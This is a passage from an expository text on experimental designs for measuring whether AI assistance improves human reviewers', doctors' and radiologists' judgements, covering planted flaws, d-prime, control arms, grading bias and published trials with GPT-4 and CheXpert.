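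Guessing correctly is much harder if the reviewer has to mark the step where the proof first fails. In a proof with 20 steps, a random mark is right 5 per cent of the time. *FLAWS* (2025) tests how well language models find errors in papers, and requires them to locate the error, partly because overall reviews and scores may not reveal where the errors are. The experimenter has to decide beforehand which marks count as correct. If the main theorem fails only because Lemma 2 does, a reviewer who marks the theorem may have noticed the consequence without finding the cause. If the assistant names Lemma 2, the reviewer can still copy the location as easily as the verdict.

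It is harder to copy the answer to a question the assistant never addressed. After the reviewer hands in the report, the experimenter can close the assistant and ask what would happen if the paper's assumptions were different. For example, also assuming that every function in the sequence is increasing would not repair Lemma 2, because the powers of x are already increasing between 0 and 1 and their limit still has a jump. Assuming instead that the nth function never differs from the limit by more than 1/n at any point would repair the lemma, because it guarantees the stronger kind of convergence the proof needs. A reviewer who copied the phrase "stronger kind of convergence" without understanding it would have to guess whether each assumption works.

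Each flaw needs new questions of this kind, and a few yes-or-no answers provide little information, since someone who guesses will get two out of two right a quarter of the time. Some reviewers will also have known the mathematics before they saw the assistant, so the experimenter has to put the same questions to a randomly chosen group that worked without it.

The experimenter can also close the assistant and ask the reviewer to explain the fault. A reviewer who pasted in the counterexample without reading it will have little to explain. One who read it a minute ago may repeat it from memory, which is a reason to test people again after a delay. Fluent speakers may get better marks than they deserve. Graders can limit this by checking specific points, such as whether the reviewer gives a working counterexample and knows that the main theorem depends on the lemma.

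### Planted flaws

In the 1990s, medical researchers planted flaws in manuscripts to study reviewers. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises controlled trials in which reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the inserted errors or weaknesses, and training helped little. Goldberg and colleagues describe a study of medical reviewing in which editors also rated the reviews of a fictitious manuscript. The ratings were somewhat correlated with the number of known flaws each reviewer had reported, so ratings carry some information about substance.

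Reviewers did far worse in an experiment at a major machine-learning conference, where only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw, according to Kim and colleagues. Makkuni (2025), in *Nihar Shah on LLMs, peer review and science integrity*, a student newspaper's report of a talk by one of the researchers, gives more detail. The team had planted errors in three papers, and these results came from the paper with the most blatant one. Fifty-four reviewers made no comment on the part that contained the error, 19 considered it sound, and one wrote that it looked "really fishy". (Makkuni doesn't account for the other five.)

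Most of these reviewers said nothing about the false argument, perhaps because they hadn't read it closely. An assistant that merely told them where to look might have helped as much as one that explained the error. Similarly, GPT-4 (an OpenAI model from 2023) found the less obvious error in another of the papers only after the researchers directed it to the right section. A trial could test this in people by explaining to one group what is wrong with Lemma 2 and only advising another group to reread it.

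The gap between one in 79 and a quarter to a third shows how much detection depends on the choice of flaw. A trial can't show whether an assistant helps if nearly everybody finds the flaw without it, or if nearly everybody misses the flaw even with it. Researchers therefore need flaws of varying difficulty, and should test them first on reviewers outside the trial.

They also need flaws that test the right ability. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), an audit of AI reviewers, gives an example in which a "2.25× speed-up" is changed to "2.5×" in one part of a paper while the results still report 2.25. A reviewer can catch that by comparing the two numbers, without understanding the method. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted errors in ten psychology papers, but the first ones were so basic that AI models caught them easily. Making the errors harder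 required deleting text as well as changing it. In one paper, the deleted text described a statistical transformation that the analysis needed, so a reader had to recognise that a step was missing.

Some faults leave no trace in the paper. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Luo et al., 2026) found that audits of research done by AI systems were 53.7 per cent accurate when based on the manuscript alone and 81.5 per cent accurate with records of how the work was done. A trial that planted such a fault and gave reviewers only the manuscript would be a poor test of their judgement.

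### Hits, false alarms and d-prime

Reviewers can find more planted flaws simply by complaining more, so a trial also has to include sound proofs. A hit is a flawed proof that the reviewer calls invalid, and a false alarm is a sound proof that the reviewer calls invalid. Psychologists combine the two rates in the sensitivity index d-prime:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50 per cent becomes 0, 80 per cent becomes 0.84 and 20 per cent becomes −0.84. A reviewer who can't tell flawed proofs from sound ones has equal rates of hits and false alarms, and so a d′ of 0.

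Suppose three groups of reviewers each judge 50 flawed proofs and 50 sound ones. One group works without help, and each of the other two uses a different AI assistant.

| | Flawed proofs called invalid | Sound proofs called invalid | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 60% | 20% | 0.25 + 0.84 = 1.09 |
| Assistant A | 80% | 40% | 0.84 + 0.25 = 1.09 |
| Assistant B | 80% | 20% | 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68 |

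Assistants A and B both raise the share of flaws that reviewers find from 60 to 80 per cent. But assistant A only makes reviewers more suspicious, so they also reject twice as many sound proofs as before. Assistant B makes them better at telling flawed proofs from sound ones. A study that counted only the flaws found would rate the two assistants equally.

The formula assumes that how suspicious proofs look to the reviewer follows a normal curve, with the same spread for sound and flawed proofs. It gives an infinite value when a rate is 0 or 100 per cent, so small studies need a correction. It also requires a fixed number of sound items. In an ordinary review, nobody can count the passages the reviewer might have wrongly criticised but didn't, so the experimenter has to ask for a separate verdict on each proof or lemma.

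A high d′ may reflect the assistant's judgement rather than the reviewer's, because a reviewer who passes on every verdict from the assistant will have the assistant's d′. Researchers can prepare the assistant's output in advance, as in the experiments with deliberately wrong advice, so that they know which flaws it mentions and can score the others separately. If reviewers with the assistant find more of those other flaws than reviewers without it, and raise no more false alarms, they can't have improved by copying. They may have learned what to look for, or the assistant may have saved them time that they spent reading the rest of the paper.

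### How one audit plants and scores errors

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues combined most of these precautions in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), which tested twelve AI reviewing systems. They made four copies each of 15 recent preprints in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. They left one copy unchanged and added four errors to each of the others: one in the citations, one in the numbers, one in the mathematics and one of a more general kind, such as a conflict between the methods and the results.

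The three altered copies contained each kind of error once in a subtle form, once in a clear form and once in a blatant form. In mathematics, a subtle error might be a wrong sign on a minor term, a clear one might be a missing normalisation factor, and a blatant one might be an equation whose units don't match. A language model proposed each edit, and the researchers kept it only if it passed an automatic check. One astrophysics paper had too few equations for mathematical errors, so there were 357 errors in total.

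To score a review, three models from different companies compared it with the list of planted errors and voted on which errors it had identified. The models disagreed or were unsure in about a third of cases, and one of them then judged those again with the full paper. All three models agreed on 93.5 per cent of the first votes. But models can agree on a wrong answer, and the researchers compared the scoring with a human's on only one paper.

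Zubeldia and colleagues used the clean copies to count false positives. Real papers contain mistakes, so the researchers couldn't treat every criticism of a clean copy as false. Software rechecked criticisms of numbers and equations, while panels of models judged the rest and could mark each one as confirmed, false or ambiguous.

The researchers' own system found 70.6 per cent of the errors in astrophysics, and GPT-5.5 with long instructions found 81.1 per cent of the errors in machine learning. When three leading models received the same one-sentence prompt, their detection rates in astrophysics ranged from 11.9 to 60.5 per cent. A trial of AI help for reviewers could therefore get very different results depending on the model and the prompt.

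Most systems had false-positive rates below 10 per cent. These rates are the share of a system's criticisms that were false, not the share of sound passages it criticised, so they can't be used to calculate d′. They can also rise when the number of false criticisms falls. On the clean machine-learning papers, long instructions reduced GPT-5.5's false criticisms from 12 to 9 and its total criticisms from 131 to 69, so its false-positive rate rose from 9 to 13 per cent.

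The audit tests AI systems on their own, so it doesn't measure how they affect human reviewers. Of the leading systems' mathematical criticisms of the clean machine-learning papers, 67 per cent were false. A reviewer given these criticisms might check them and reject most, or might repeat them to the authors. Researchers could find out by giving human reviewers the same altered and clean copies, and giving a randomly chosen half of the reviewers the AI's comments as well.

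### Groups that get only part of the help

Comparing reviewers who have an AI assistant with reviewers who get no help mixes several effects. The assistant may improve the reviewers' prose, prompt them to reread their reports or tell them something new about the paper. Researchers can separate these effects by adding control arms, which are extra randomly assigned groups that each get one part of the help.

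In a wording-only arm, reviewers use a tool that improves the grammar, order and clarity of their reports but is not given the paper. If the ratings of their reports rise as much as those of reviewers with the full assistant, the ratings provide no evidence that the assistant's comments on the science helped. While tidying a sentence, the wording tool may turn a vague doubt into a definite claim, which changes the judgement as well as the wording, so someone has to check its edits.

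Conferences would find a wording-only arm hard to enforce if reviewers could use their own software. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) tested five AI-text detectors. The detectors often labelled reviews as AI-written when a person had written them and used a model only to polish them. An organiser therefore couldn't use them to tell reviewers who followed the rule from those who had a model write the review.

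The permissive policy at ICML 2026 was close to a wording-only arm, but it also let reviewers use models to understand the paper. In the conference's survey, 73.8 per cent of reviewers who had used a model had polished their text with it and 66.5 per cent had used it to understand the paper, so many must have done both. The slightly higher ratings under that policy could have come from the polishing or from the help with understanding. The NeurIPS 2026 trial has no wording-only arm, so a difference in ratings between its assisted and unassisted reviewers could also come from wording.

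Another group can receive generic feedback that would suit any mathematical paper, such as "Check that each lemma follows from its assumptions". This arm measures how much reviewers gain just from being prompted to look again. Like the placebo explanations in the chess experiment, generic feedback should look as serious as the specific feedback, since reviewers who find it useless may stop reading. It may also help. Most of the 79 reviewers made no comment on the faulty passage, and a reminder to check every proof might have led some of them to it. If specific feedback did no better than the reminder, a conference could use the reminder and avoid paying for the AI.

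In a further arm, which has no reviewers, the researchers submit the AI's text unedited and grade it along with the others. Such text can score well, as Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) show in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. In their study, 45 scientists judged 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. They decided whether each criticism was correct, then whether a correct criticism was significant, and finally whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. On a measure that combined the three, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0 per cent and the top-rated human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2 per cent.

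Suppose a trial used the same measure and found that reviewers scored 48 per cent alone and 60 per cent with GPT-5.2. This would look like a large improvement in reviewing unless the trial had an AI-only arm, from which the researchers could see that the AI's text could have earned the same score unread. That wouldn't prove the reviewers had copied, because they might have reached 60 per cent with different criticisms. The researchers would have to compare the reviewers' criticisms with the AI's, and overlap alone wouldn't prove copying, since an independent reviewer will sometimes raise the same point. In the *Nature* study, a single AI reviewer raised 27.1 per cent of the points made by a given human reviewer, and a second human raised 25.8 per cent.

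At a conference, human reviewers must not see the AI-only reviews, or the experiment's arms will influence each other. EMNLP, a computational linguistics conference, is testing AI reviews in 2026 by showing them only to authors, after the period for responding to reviewers has ended.

### A two-by-two trial

Researchers can study wording help and substantive help together by giving some reviewers only wording help, some only substantive help, some both and some neither. Suppose a study randomly assigns reviewers to these four groups, plants flaws in every paper, and has graders rate the reports on a seven-point scale without knowing which group each reviewer was in. The results below are invented.

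| Help | Average rating | Planted flaws found |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4.0 | 30% |
| Wording only | 4.5 | 31% |
| Substantive only | 4.6 | 42% |
| Both | 5.0 | 43% |

Substantive help raises the share of flaws found by twelve percentage points, while wording help raises it by only one. But substantive help raises the rating by an average of 0.55 points (0.6 for reviewers without wording help and 0.5 for those with it), and wording help raises it by an average of 0.45 (0.5 for reviewers without substantive help and 0.4 for those with it). Someone who saw only the ratings would wrongly conclude that wording help provides about four-fifths of the benefit of substantive help.

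The one-point gain may be due to chance. If each group had 1,000 independent opportunities to find a flaw, the 95 per cent interval for the effect of wording help would run from about −2 to +4 points, and the interval for substantive help from about 9 to 15. The trial could show that any effect of wording help on finding flaws was much smaller than that of substantive help, but not that there was no effect.

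These results would still not show that substantive help improved anybody's reasoning. Suppose the reviewers find 30 per cent of the flaws themselves and then paste in everything the assistant reports. If the assistant finds 17 per cent of all the flaws, and the same share of those the reviewers miss, the total is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.17, or about 42 per cent. An assistant much weaker than the reviewers could therefore produce the whole gain without the reviewers learning anything. To rule this out, researchers would need the AI-only arm, a separate score for flaws the assistant didn't mention, or questions that reviewers answer after the assistant is closed. They would also need to include sound papers, to check that false alarms didn't increase too.

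### Grading the content of a report

When researchers have only the reports and can't plant flaws in the papers, they can still reduce the influence of style by rewriting every report before grading. An editor who doesn't know which reviewers had AI help might turn each report into a list of claims in the same plain style, with the same length limit. A finding such as "Lemma 2 is false, the powers of x are a counterexample, and the main theorem depends on it" would then look much the same whether the original was elegant or clumsy.

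Rewriting can remove substance. If the editor shortens that sentence to "The proof of Lemma 2 has a problem", a reviewer who found a counterexample looks no better than one who had a vague doubt. A language model doing the rewriting might instead add a reason the reviewer never gave. Researchers can use planted flaws to check for both errors. Suppose 40 of 100 original reports correctly explain the fault in Lemma 2. If only 31 of the rewritten ones do, the rewriting has removed content, and if 46 do, it has added some. Either change could bias the comparison if it affected one group of reports more than another.

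Grading each criticism separately, as Kim, Yoon and colleagues did, avoids some of this, since repeating points doesn't make any single criticism more correct. But format may still influence the graders. The AI reviewers supported each claim with quotations from the paper, its code or outside references, while the human reviewers wrote as they liked, and this may have affected how the graders judged whether the evidence was sufficient. The method is also slow. The 45 scientists spent 469 hours grading, or about nine and a half minutes on each criticism.

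When reviewers submit a draft before they get help and a revised report afterwards, researchers can instead classify each edit.

| Type of edit | Draft | Revised report |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Lemma 2's proof, I don't buy it." | "I am not convinced by the proof of Lemma 2." |
| Added detail | "Lemma 2 is false." | "Lemma 2 is false, as the powers of x show." |
| New claim | – | "Lemma 5 may divide by zero." |
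| Withdrawn claim | "The authors never state the interval." | – |
| Changed verdict | "The main theorem is correct." | "The main theorem does not follow." |

If nearly all the edits concern wording, the AI tool probably did little to improve the reviewer's verdicts. The other edits still need to be marked right or wrong, because they can introduce errors, such as the false new claim about Lemma 5. Withdrawn claims need particular attention because deleting a mistaken criticism improves the report but also shortens it, so graders who favour long reports may give it a lower mark.

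The categories can be hard to apply. Changing "I am not convinced by Lemma 2" to "Lemma 2 is false" alters only a few words but makes a much stronger claim. Two people should classify the edits independently, following written rules and without knowing which reviewers had help. They will still see only what changed, so they will put a new claim that the reviewer worked out in the same category as one pasted from the assistant.

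### Graders who disagree or share a bias

Human graders often disagree about reviews. At NeurIPS 2022, Goldberg and colleagues found disagreement rates of 28 to 32 per cent between people who evaluated the same reviews, about as high as the rates among reviewers who score the same papers. If the disagreement is random, it makes a real effect harder to detect but doesn't favour either group. Researchers can compensate by averaging several graders' scores or collecting more reports. Averaging doesn't remove a preference that most graders share, such as one for longer reports.

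AI graders are cheap enough to mark every report many times, but they have their own biases. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites work by Li and colleagues in which changing a paper's rhetoric, but not its content, changed the scores AI reviewers gave it. Goldberg and colleagues note that language models also strongly favour longer answers when grading other models' output. Adding more models helps less than one might expect. In an experiment that *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* summarises, nine model judges made the same mistakes so often that the panel was worth only about two independent votes.

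AI graders are probably safer on narrow questions, such as whether a report mentions a particular planted flaw, than on overall quality. Researchers should still have people check a sample from every arm, because a model may recognize a mention of the flaw more easily in polished prose than in a clumsy sentence that makes the same point.

### Why adjusting for length does not settle the matter

Researchers often try to remove the effect of length with a regression, a statistical method that estimates how ratings would differ if the reports were equally long. In the ICML trial, ratings were 0.20 points higher for every extra 1,000 characters of average review length, so adjusting for length roughly halved the small rating gap between the two policies. Kim and colleagues present the analysis as exploratory and don't claim that length caused the higher ratings.

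Help from an AI assistant can change a report's length. If the assistant leads a reviewer to understand the fault in Lemma 2 and add a counterexample, the report becomes both longer and better, and adjusting for length would subtract part of that benefit. If the assistant added only padding, the same adjustment might be reasonable. The regression treats these cases the same because it includes the number of characters but not the content.

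Adjusting for length can also undo the benefit of random assignment. Suppose half of all reviewers are careful and half are hasty. Without help, careful reviewers write 3,000 characters and find 40 per cent of the flaws, while hasty reviewers write 2,000 characters and find 20 per cent. Now suppose an assistant pads the hasty reviewers' reports to 3,000 characters and has no other effect. The assisted and unassisted groups both find 30 per cent of the flaws on average. But among reports of 3,000 characters, the unassisted ones all come from careful reviewers, who find 40 per cent, while the assisted ones come from both kinds, who average 30 per cent. A researcher who adjusts for length would therefore wrongly conclude that the assistant lowered flaw-finding by ten percentage points.

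An experimenter can control length fairly by setting the same limit for everyone before the trial starts, or by assigning length at random, as in the experiment with padded reviews. But a limit may force careful reviewers to leave out good points, so it should leave enough room for a counterexample.

### When clearer writing is clearer thinking

All these methods assume that researchers can separate wording from judgement. A serious objection is that writing clearly is part of thinking clearly. A reviewer who tries to replace "I am not convinced by Lemma 2" with something more precise has to work out which step fails, and may find the fault or realise that the step is correct. One ICLR reviewer had called an assumption strong, and discussed two earlier algorithms when the AI feedback asked for an explanation. If this happens often, researchers who dismiss every gain from wording help as superficial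 will miss improvements in judgement.

The two-by-two trial can test this objection, provided reviewers give their final verdicts after they finish rewriting. If wording help improves thinking, reviewers who get it should find more planted flaws without raising more false alarms, or do better on questions about changed assumptions. A rise in flaws found from 30 to 38 per cent with wording help alone would support the objection. The invented result of 31 per cent counts against it, because the upper end of the interval is a gain of only about four points. This result would apply only to flaws like those in the trial, since clearer writing might improve a reviewer's judgement of a paper's importance without helping them find a false lemma.

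It also matters who does the rewriting. If struggling to write clearly improves people's thinking, a tool that returns a polished paragraph may remove that benefit. Researchers could compare it with a tool that underlines unclear sentences and leaves the reviewer to fix them. If reviewers found more flaws with the underlining tool but not with the polishing tool, that would be good evidence that writing had improved their thinking. It would also give conferences a reason to be careful about automatic polishing. Reviewers who do their own rewriting will probably spend longer on the paper, so another group should spend the same extra time rereading it without changing their reports.

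## Trials with doctors, radiologists and judges

Researchers who study doctors, radiologists and judges work with real patients and defendants, or with records of them, and the right answer may be disputed or may never be known. So they usually can't plant a flaw and see who finds it.

Experts are also scarce, and their time is expensive. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested 50 doctors and offered the senior ones up to $200 each for a one-hour session. With so few people, differences in skill between the groups can look like effects of the AI. Suppose doctors' true scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If researchers split 50 doctors at random into two groups of 25, the groups' averages will differ by more than 5.5 points about one time in 20 because of skill alone.

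The ground truth in these trials is often an opinion. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on chest X-rays. Two economists on the team also worked on the fact-checking study with GPT-4o's probabilities. The team points out that doctors can confirm an enlarged heart only through imaging, chest surgery or an autopsy. Follow-up tests don't solve the problem, because doctors order them mainly for patients whose X-rays already look suspicious.

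Experts may also have information that the AI lacks. A cloudy area on an X-ray could be pus from pneumonia, but if the patient has no persistent cough, cancer becomes more likely. Hiding the patient's history from radiologists in an experiment removes one of the main reasons for keeping them involved.

Finally, people in a study may take more care than usual because someone is watching, or less because no patient will suffer from a mistake. Agarwal and colleagues checked for this by comparing their participants with the radiologists who had originally diagnosed the same patients, and found no discernible difference in accuracy.

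### Randomizing people, order or cases

An experimenter can randomly assign the AI to people, to periods of each person's work or to individual cases.

| Design | What chance decides | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between-subjects | Which people get the AI | Nobody carries anything over from one condition to another | Differences in skill hide the effect unless many people take part |
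| Crossover | The order in which each person works with and without the AI | Each person serves as their own control | Memory, practice or learning carries over |
| Case-randomized | Which cases come with AI advice | It works with a single decision-maker doing their normal job | Advice on one case may influence the next, and other decision-makers may differ |

In a crossover trial, a participant may see the same case both with and without the AI. A radiologist who remembers the AI's prediction isn't really working alone, so researchers leave a gap, called a washout period, between the two readings. In one part of the X-ray experiment, 33 radiologists judged 60 patients under four conditions, with at least two weeks between sessions. Their answers moved towards the AI's prediction when it was on the screen, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session, which suggests that the gap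 was long enough.

A washout period lets people forget particular cases but doesn't remove lasting learning, which can still hide part of the AI's benefit. Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that accuracy depended on the order of the conditions, though radiologists got faster as they became used to the software.

In another design, 159 radiologists saw each patient only once and switched conditions after every 15 patients. Another 35 followed a sequential design, working through 50 patients without the AI and then again with it.

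### Fifty doctors and GPT-4

In a between-subjects trial in late 2023, Goh and colleagues randomly gave half of the doctors access to GPT-4 in addition to their usual resources, such as Google and medical reference sites. The other half had only the usual resources. All the doctors worked in general medicine or emergency care, and about half were still training in their specialty. They had an hour to complete up to six written cases based on real patients. The cases had never been published, so they should not have been in GPT-4's training data.

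The doctors didn't just name a disease. For each case they filled in a grid with three possible diagnoses and the findings for and against each one. Suppose a patient has become suddenly breathless after a long flight and has a mild fever. Part of the grid might look like this:

| Possible diagnosis | Findings in favour | Findings against |
|---|---|---|
| Blood clot in the lung | Sudden breathlessness after a long flight | No swelling in either leg |
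| Pneumonia | Mild fever | No cough |
| Asthma | Breathlessness | No wheezing |

The doctors then chose the most likely diagnosis and listed up to three next steps, such as tests.

Graders who didn't know which doctors had GPT-4 scored three diagnoses from each doctor. They gave 1 point if a diagnosis was plausible, up to 2 for the findings in its favour and up to 2 for the findings against it. A doctor who listed an implausible diagnosis could still earn the points for reasoning sensibly about it. Doctors also earned points for next steps and for a final diagnosis, which received 2 points if it was the best one and 1 if it was plausible or not specific enough. The findings for and against the three diagnoses were worth up to 12 points, six times as many as the final diagnosis.

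| | Median score | Range of the middle half of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors with usual resources | 74% | 63–84% |
| Doctors with usual resources and GPT-4 | 76% | 66–87% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% | 82–97% |

In an intention-to-treat comparison, the researchers estimated an effect of 2 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from −4 to 8. They had planned the trial to detect a difference of 8 points. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the interval rules out a large benefit but not a modest one, so the trial doesn't show that doctors do equally well with and without the model.

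The evidence on final diagnoses is even less certain. The odds that a diagnosis was at least partly correct were 1.9 times as high with GPT-4, but the interval ran from 0.9 to 4.0. If 70 per cent of the unassisted doctors' diagnoses had been at least partly correct, the figure with GPT-4 would be about 82 per cent, and the data would be compatible with anything from 68 to 90 per cent. GPT-4 may have helped doctors name the right disease without much improving their answers in the rest of the grid.

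GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent, 16 points above the doctors without it after statistical adjustment. But the researchers used it differently from the doctors who had access to it. They wrote and refined a prompt, ran it three times on the six cases and submitted the answers unedited, while those doctors received no training in prompting and could use the chatbot however they liked. People had also already selected and summarised the facts in each case, whereas a doctor with a real patient has to decide what to ask and what to examine.

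Commentators have suggested that the doctors wrote poor prompts, stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial tested none of these explanations. The doctors gave no answers before they used GPT-4, so the scores can't show how often it changed their minds.

### Whether the grid measures reasoning

Scoring well on the grid by luck is harder than guessing a diagnosis. A doctor who guesses that the breathless patient has a clot, but can't connect it to the flight, will lose marks. A good score in the group without GPT-4 is therefore reasonable evidence that the doctor understood the case.

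The grid score is weaker evidence of a doctor's reasoning in the group with GPT-4, because the model can fill in the whole grid. GPT-4 scored 92 per cent on its own, so copied text could have earned very high marks. The assisted doctors scored much lower, so most of them can't have handed in answers of that quality. But a doctor who copied two findings from the chatbot would have received the same marks as one who worked them out after a hint.

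The grid can also miss good reasoning. An experienced doctor may recognise a condition at once and write down only the finding that settled the diagnosis. Goh and colleagues report substantial agreement between graders (a kappa of 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), so the graders applied the rubric fairly consistently. But they could agree on the marks for a list of findings without knowing how the doctor had arrived at it.

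Filling in the grid may have changed how the doctors thought. The grid comes from structured reflection, a method medical teachers developed to make doctors consider evidence against their favoured diagnosis. Both groups had to use it, but doctors aren't necessarily asked to consider such evidence on an ordinary shift. The trial measured what GPT-4 added for doctors who already had to look for contrary evidence. Without the grid, they might have gained more from the alternative diagnoses GPT-4 suggested, or might have checked them less.

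Researchers could test whether doctors understood the grid or only copied it by asking the kind of question used for planted flaws. With the chatbot closed, they could ask each doctor how the diagnosis would change if the patient hadn't flown but had a fever of 40°C and a cough. A doctor who had only copied the grid couldn't find the answer there.

### Other medical trials with GPT-4

Doctors appear to have gained more in another trial, which tested decisions about patient care rather than diagnosis. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* randomly assigned 92 doctors to use their usual resources with or without GPT-4. They answered open-ended questions about five cases, which were scored using rubrics that experts had agreed on over several rounds of discussion. The doctors with GPT-4 scored roughly six points higher on average.

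Questions about patient management often have no clearly right answer, so the rubric has to give credit for covering the considerations that experts thought important. A language model is good at listing such considerations. The doctors may have weighed the options better, or they may have included more items because its output reminded them. Such reminders could well benefit patients, even if the doctors became no better at choosing between options.

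*From Tool to Teammate* followed up on the diagnostic trial's disappointing result. Its researchers gave GPT-4 standing instructions designed to support collaboration with a clinician, and tested it in a randomized trial that again scored structured reflection. This addresses the possibility that doctors gained little because they didn't know how to prompt the model. But better instructions may also produce better text to copy, so higher scores with a redesigned chatbot could come from either better reasoning or copying.

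*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* tested how the format of GPT-4's explanations affected physicians' diagnoses of published image cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. GPT-4 might have seen some of these cases in training, which would make its help look better than it would be with new patients. The researchers therefore based their main findings on comparisons between groups that all had GPT-4 but saw different kinds of explanation. Familiar cases could raise the scores of all these groups, but would be less likely to favour one format over another.

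All four trials used GPT-4. A stronger model would give doctors better advice but might also give them less reason to check it, as Dell'Acqua's model of recruiters predicts. The GPT-4 results therefore don't show whether newer systems would help more.

### Varying the AI and the patient's history

In the X-ray experiment, Agarwal and colleagues tested 227 professional radiologists on 324 past cases from Stanford. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 image classifier trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It uses only the X-ray and gives a probability for each of several conditions, without reasons.

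The researchers showed radiologists the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's history, or with both. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. Radiologists gave their own probability for each condition and said whether they recommended treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad categories: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

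To establish the ground truth, five experienced chest radiologists from another hospital judged every case using the X-ray and the patient's history. If they gave a condition an average probability above 50 per cent, the researchers counted it as present. "Accuracy" here means agreement with this panel, which could be wrong.

The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. A statistical rule that combined the AI's probability with a radiologist's unassisted estimate would have been more accurate than 86 per cent of them, so there was some room for the AI and radiologists to complement each other.

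The radiologists didn't achieve this gain. Seeing the AI's predictions narrowed the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's by 18.3 per cent, but didn't make them more accurate on average. Seeing the patient's history did reduce their average error, by 4.0 per cent, which suggests that the history contained useful information that the AI lacked. However, the expert panel had also read the history, so seeing it may have brought the radiologists closer to the panel's opinion even where the panel was wrong.

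The average effect of the AI was close to zero because it helped radiologists in some cases and made them worse in others. They improved when the AI gave a condition a very low probability, and got worse when the probability was in the middle of the range. They also improved on cases where they had been unsure without the AI, and got worse on cases where they had been confident that nothing was wrong.

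The results grouped by the radiologists' own confidence are harder to interpret, because people's answers vary a little from one reading to the next. A radiologist who gives an extremely low probability once will tend to give a less extreme one the next time, with or without AI. Since most low probabilities are correct, this alone would make second readings of those cases look worse. The results grouped by the AI's confidence don't have this problem, because the AI's prediction for a case stays the same.

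### How radiologists weighed the AI's information

The radiologists became less accurate when the AI was unsure. Extra information can't lower average accuracy if people weigh it correctly, so the radiologists must have combined the information wrongly. To find out how, Agarwal and colleagues studied the radiologists who had judged the same patients both with and without the AI.

They took each radiologist's unassisted probabilities as a summary of what that person could see for themselves. From all the cases, they then estimated how likely a condition was to be present, given both the radiologist's unassisted answers and the AI's predictions. This is what someone who combined the two correctly would have reported. Finally, they compared it with what the radiologist did report after seeing the AI, using the equation

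log(final odds) = *b* × (AI's evidence) + *d* × log(odds from own reading).

The odds are the probability that the condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The AI's evidence is the logarithm of the factor by which its prediction should multiply those odds. If a person uses both sources correctly, *b* and *d* both equal 1.

The estimates were 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*, so the radiologists gave the AI far too little weight relative to their own reading. Suppose a radiologist thinks a condition is 20 per cent likely (odds of 1 to 4), and the AI's prediction should multiply the odds by 4. The correct answer would be 50 per cent, but with the estimated weights the radiologist would report about 30 per cent.

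Giving the AI too little weight can't by itself explain why it made some answers worse. A radiologist who moves from 20 to 30 per cent when the evidence justifies 50 has still moved in the right direction. The researchers therefore compared a version of the model in which radiologists allowed for the AI having read the same X-ray with one in which they didn't. The second version fitted much better. Kong and colleagues modelled this kind of double counting, but found little of it among the online workers in ChatBench.

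Ignoring the overlap can move a person's judgement in the wrong direction. Suppose one patient in ten has a condition, and a radiologist notices a shadow on one patient's X-ray. The AI usually gives patients with such a shadow a 60 per cent chance of having the condition, but it gives this patient 30 per cent. This should reassure the radiologist, because the estimate is low for someone with a shadow. A radiologist who treats the estimate as independent of the shadow will instead become more worried, because 30 per cent is higher than one in ten.

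According to the estimates, treating the AI as independent would push the radiologist the wrong way in 22.5 per cent of readings. In those readings, seeing the AI's prediction increased the average error by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another 25.1 per cent, the model predicted that the AI would help, and the error fell by 0.095. In the rest, where the model made no clear prediction, the error rose by 0.032. Weighted by frequency, these effects almost cancel out.

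The argument assumes that radiologists' unassisted probabilities capture everything their reading has in common with the AI's. If a radiologist noticed something on the X-ray that didn't show up in those probabilities, the estimate of the correct answer could be wrong. The researchers also did not preregister this part of the analysis. They don't claim to know whether the radiologists reasoned badly or misunderstood how the AI worked, since both could produce the same probabilities.

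### Dividing cases between radiologists and AI

The researchers used the results to calculate whether the AI, a radiologist alone or a radiologist with the AI should judge each case. They assumed that a radiologist's time costs $10 per patient with or without the AI, because the AI didn't make radiologists faster.

When the AI was confident that a condition was absent, radiologists did better with it than without it, but the AI alone did better still. When the AI was unsure, radiologists did better without it. A radiologist using the AI was therefore the best option in few cases.

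The best division also depends on the cost of missing a disease. In the calculation for cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If the cost is very high, people should take part in 51 per cent of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. If people combined the information correctly, most cases that needed a person would instead go to someone who could see the prediction.

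This arrangement, another form of hybridization, assumes that radiologists would judge the cases sent to them as they did in the experiment. If they knew the AI had already handled the easy cases, they might expect more disease and look harder for it. The calculation also treats one condition at a time, whereas a radiologist normally reports on everything in the image. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether keeping people and AI apart would also be best with generative AI, which can give reasons as well as probabilities.

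### An algorithm in a bail court

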